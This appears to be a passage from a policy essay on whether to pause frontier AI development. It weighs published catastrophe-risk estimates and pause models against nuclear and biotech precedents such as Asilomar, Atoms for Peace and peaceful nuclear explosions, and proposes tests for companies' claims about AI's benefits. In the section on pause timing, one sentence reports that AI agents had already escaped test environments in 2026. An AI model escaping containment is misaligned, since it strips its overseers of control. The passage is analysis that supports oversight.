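Published estimates of the total risk are far above 0.075 percentage points. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. Amodei has put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses 15 percent for a catastrophe and cites a median of about 5 percent for extinction. These are opinions, and they describe different events. But if the chance of extinction is 5 percent, a year's delay needs to remove only 1/67 of that risk to break even in the basic case. On the same assumptions, no delay is justified if the total risk is below 0.075 points.

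It is harder to tell whether a year of waiting would remove even that much. Two models from late 2026 show large effects. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the probability of catastrophe is 80 percent if rivals race and 6.7 percent if both keep to a 24-month pause. If AI takes twice as long to advance at full speed, the figures are 87 and 26 percent. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a 12-month pause reduces the probability from 75 to 40 percent in one example. Both models start from risks much higher than most published estimates, so they are better evidence of how a pause could work than of how much it would reduce risk.

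They also raise the question of when to pause development. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* assumes that a month of safety research makes all later development safer but prolongs the danger in the laboratory by a month. A late pause can therefore do more harm than good, because less of the dangerous work is still ahead. Bostrom favors a late pause of months or a few years, after researchers have a finished system to study but before they release it widely. The disagreement depends on how dangerous such a system is while its developers hold it back. There is at least some danger, since AI agents had already got out of test environments in 2026.

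Pauses can also fail for political reasons. Among the many ways Bostrom lists, a pause could come too early and discredit the next one, or work could move to armed forces or less careful countries. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, two closely matched countries may keep racing even when both expect ruin, because each fears the other's lead more than ruin. In the baseline case of *Agreements Have a Clock*, a mutual pause can last only until a review at about month 19, or month 25 if the parties match each other's safety research.

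The pause before Asilomar is the most encouraging precedent. It lasted about seven months, covered only certain experiments, and gave scientists time to work out the precautions that let most of the research go ahead. The delay to Project Chariot was similarly useful because biologists spent it finding out how fallout reached people's food.

Amodei, who made one of the best-known promises about AI and medicine, called for a slowdown in September 2026, writing that people "must make wise use of the time we gain" (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*). On 30 November he disclosed a training delay and called for guardrails (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). His position shows that someone can expect enormous benefits from AI and still think waiting is worth it. Earlier in November, however,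 an outside group said that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*), so a company's promise to slow down needs checking as much as its promise of a cure.

### Sharing the benefits

Another argument for frontier AI is that everyone will share in its benefits, and some proposals offer those benefits in exchange for controls. Hatz describes "Chips for Peace", a 2024 plan by Cullen O'Keefe modeled on Atoms for Peace. Its members would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits broadly and jointly restrict the supply of chips and other essential inputs to countries that stayed out. A plan called NPT+ would limit the spread of advanced AI, set rules for its use and create a system for sharing its benefits. In 2023, the leaders of OpenAI proposed an international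 body like the IAEA.

Most of the researchers Hatz reviewed doubt that anyone could copy the IAEA for AI. The agency has had trouble enforcing its own rules, and inspectors can track uranium more easily than software. Private companies lead AI development, and governments disagree about how dangerous AI is. The best reply is that inspectors could track advanced chips, which are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. One study in the review argues that this could make an AI treaty about as manageable to verify as nuclear treaties have been. But chips give off no radiation to help inspectors find them, and AI models, unlike reactors, can spread by being copied.

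Under Atoms for Peace, India received its reactor and heavy water before the parties had agreed on what "peaceful" meant. AI suppliers who want to set conditions should settle them before they hand anything over, because they have little to bargain with afterward.

Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered countries the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions without giving them the devices. AI companies already do something similar when they let customers use a model over the internet but don't share its *weights*, the numbers produced by training that anyone would need to run a copy. No country ever used Article V, mainly because peaceful explosions were not worth buying. The arrangement has a better chance of providing the promised benefits with AI, because AI services are worth buying.

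There are two good objections to sharing AI by renting it out. A country that rents its AI depends on the supplier's prices and goodwill, which is much like the inequality India objected to in nuclear technology. A customer can also misuse an AI service for hacking, whereas nobody can turn a gas well made using a nuclear explosion back into a bomb. Sharing strengthens the case for a system that is worth building, because it makes the gains fairer, but it doesn't change the expected harm of building a dangerous one.

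### Tests for a benefit claim

Anyone who asks for money, a permit or an exemption because of AI's benefits should name the best safer alternative and compare results with it. The earlier programs support this test more strongly than any other. Hydraulic fracturing was about as cheap as nuclear gas extraction, reactors supplied medical isotopes, and the canal commission preferred ordinary machinery. The test can also favor the riskier option, as it did with the bomb at Urtabulak. It works only if the alternative is another way to achieve the public benefit, not just another way to answer the same scientific question, which is how the American rules for virus research treat alternatives.

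A promise should also have a date and a result that outsiders can recognize. The clean bomb was said to be a few years away for more than a decade. In 1973, the federal government promised Colorado that further gas explosions would depend on the results of Rio Blanco, and those results then counted against the next project. This example gives moderate support for setting such terms, because cost and public opposition were also stopping the program. Deadlines can also be too strict. American scientists had built a generator for the isotope technetium-99m by 1958, but doctors did not start using the isotope in patients until the early 1960s, and it is now the most common one in medical scans. A missed date is a good reason to lower an estimate of the benefit and withhold special treatment, but not necessarily to end the research.

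Someone who does not profit from the technology should judge the claim. The AEC's optimism about safety, the canal commission's caution and the GAO's work on gas support this, but the NIH's rules for recombinant DNA are a counterexample, so the support is moderate. Independence also has a drawback, because the people who know a technology best often work on it. The same conflict of interest now exists in AI. In Anthropic's roadshow video, made for investors ahead of its sale of shares to the public, Amodei said that four major diseases could stop being unsolved problems in less than ten years, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026). His 2024 essay had counted the years only from the arrival of powerful AI. *Disease relics* (Reece, 2026) quotes a clip in which he called cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness future "relics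 of the past". He may be sincere and right, but a regulator should not take its estimate of p from a company that is selling shares.

After a decision, someone should compare the promised benefits with the results. Measurements at Gasbuggy gave later planners evidence beyond the original promises, but reviewers of pathogen research still have little such evidence. Anthropic's published figures for Project Glasswing let outsiders find mistakes in both the company's totals and its critics' arithmetic. The case for making these comparisons rests mostly on common sense and a few examples. These programs provide no evidence that routine checks improved later decisions, because almost nobody carried them out.

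A peaceful or scientific purpose should not be enough to exempt dangerous work. Biopreparat is strong evidence for this, and India's 1974 test is good evidence, because both governments could describe military capabilities in peaceful terms that outsiders could not disprove. Some exemptions are still necessary, because vaccine research would stop without them. The 1976 treaty on peaceful explosions based its exemption on size, with a ceiling of 150 kilotons, and on location, both of which inspectors could check. The rules after Asilomar set precautions according to the organisms and genes in an experiment. An exemption for AI research could likewise depend on what a system can do, whether it can reach the internet and who can inspect it. These limits would be harder to set than the treaty's because they would have to stay meaningful as models improve.
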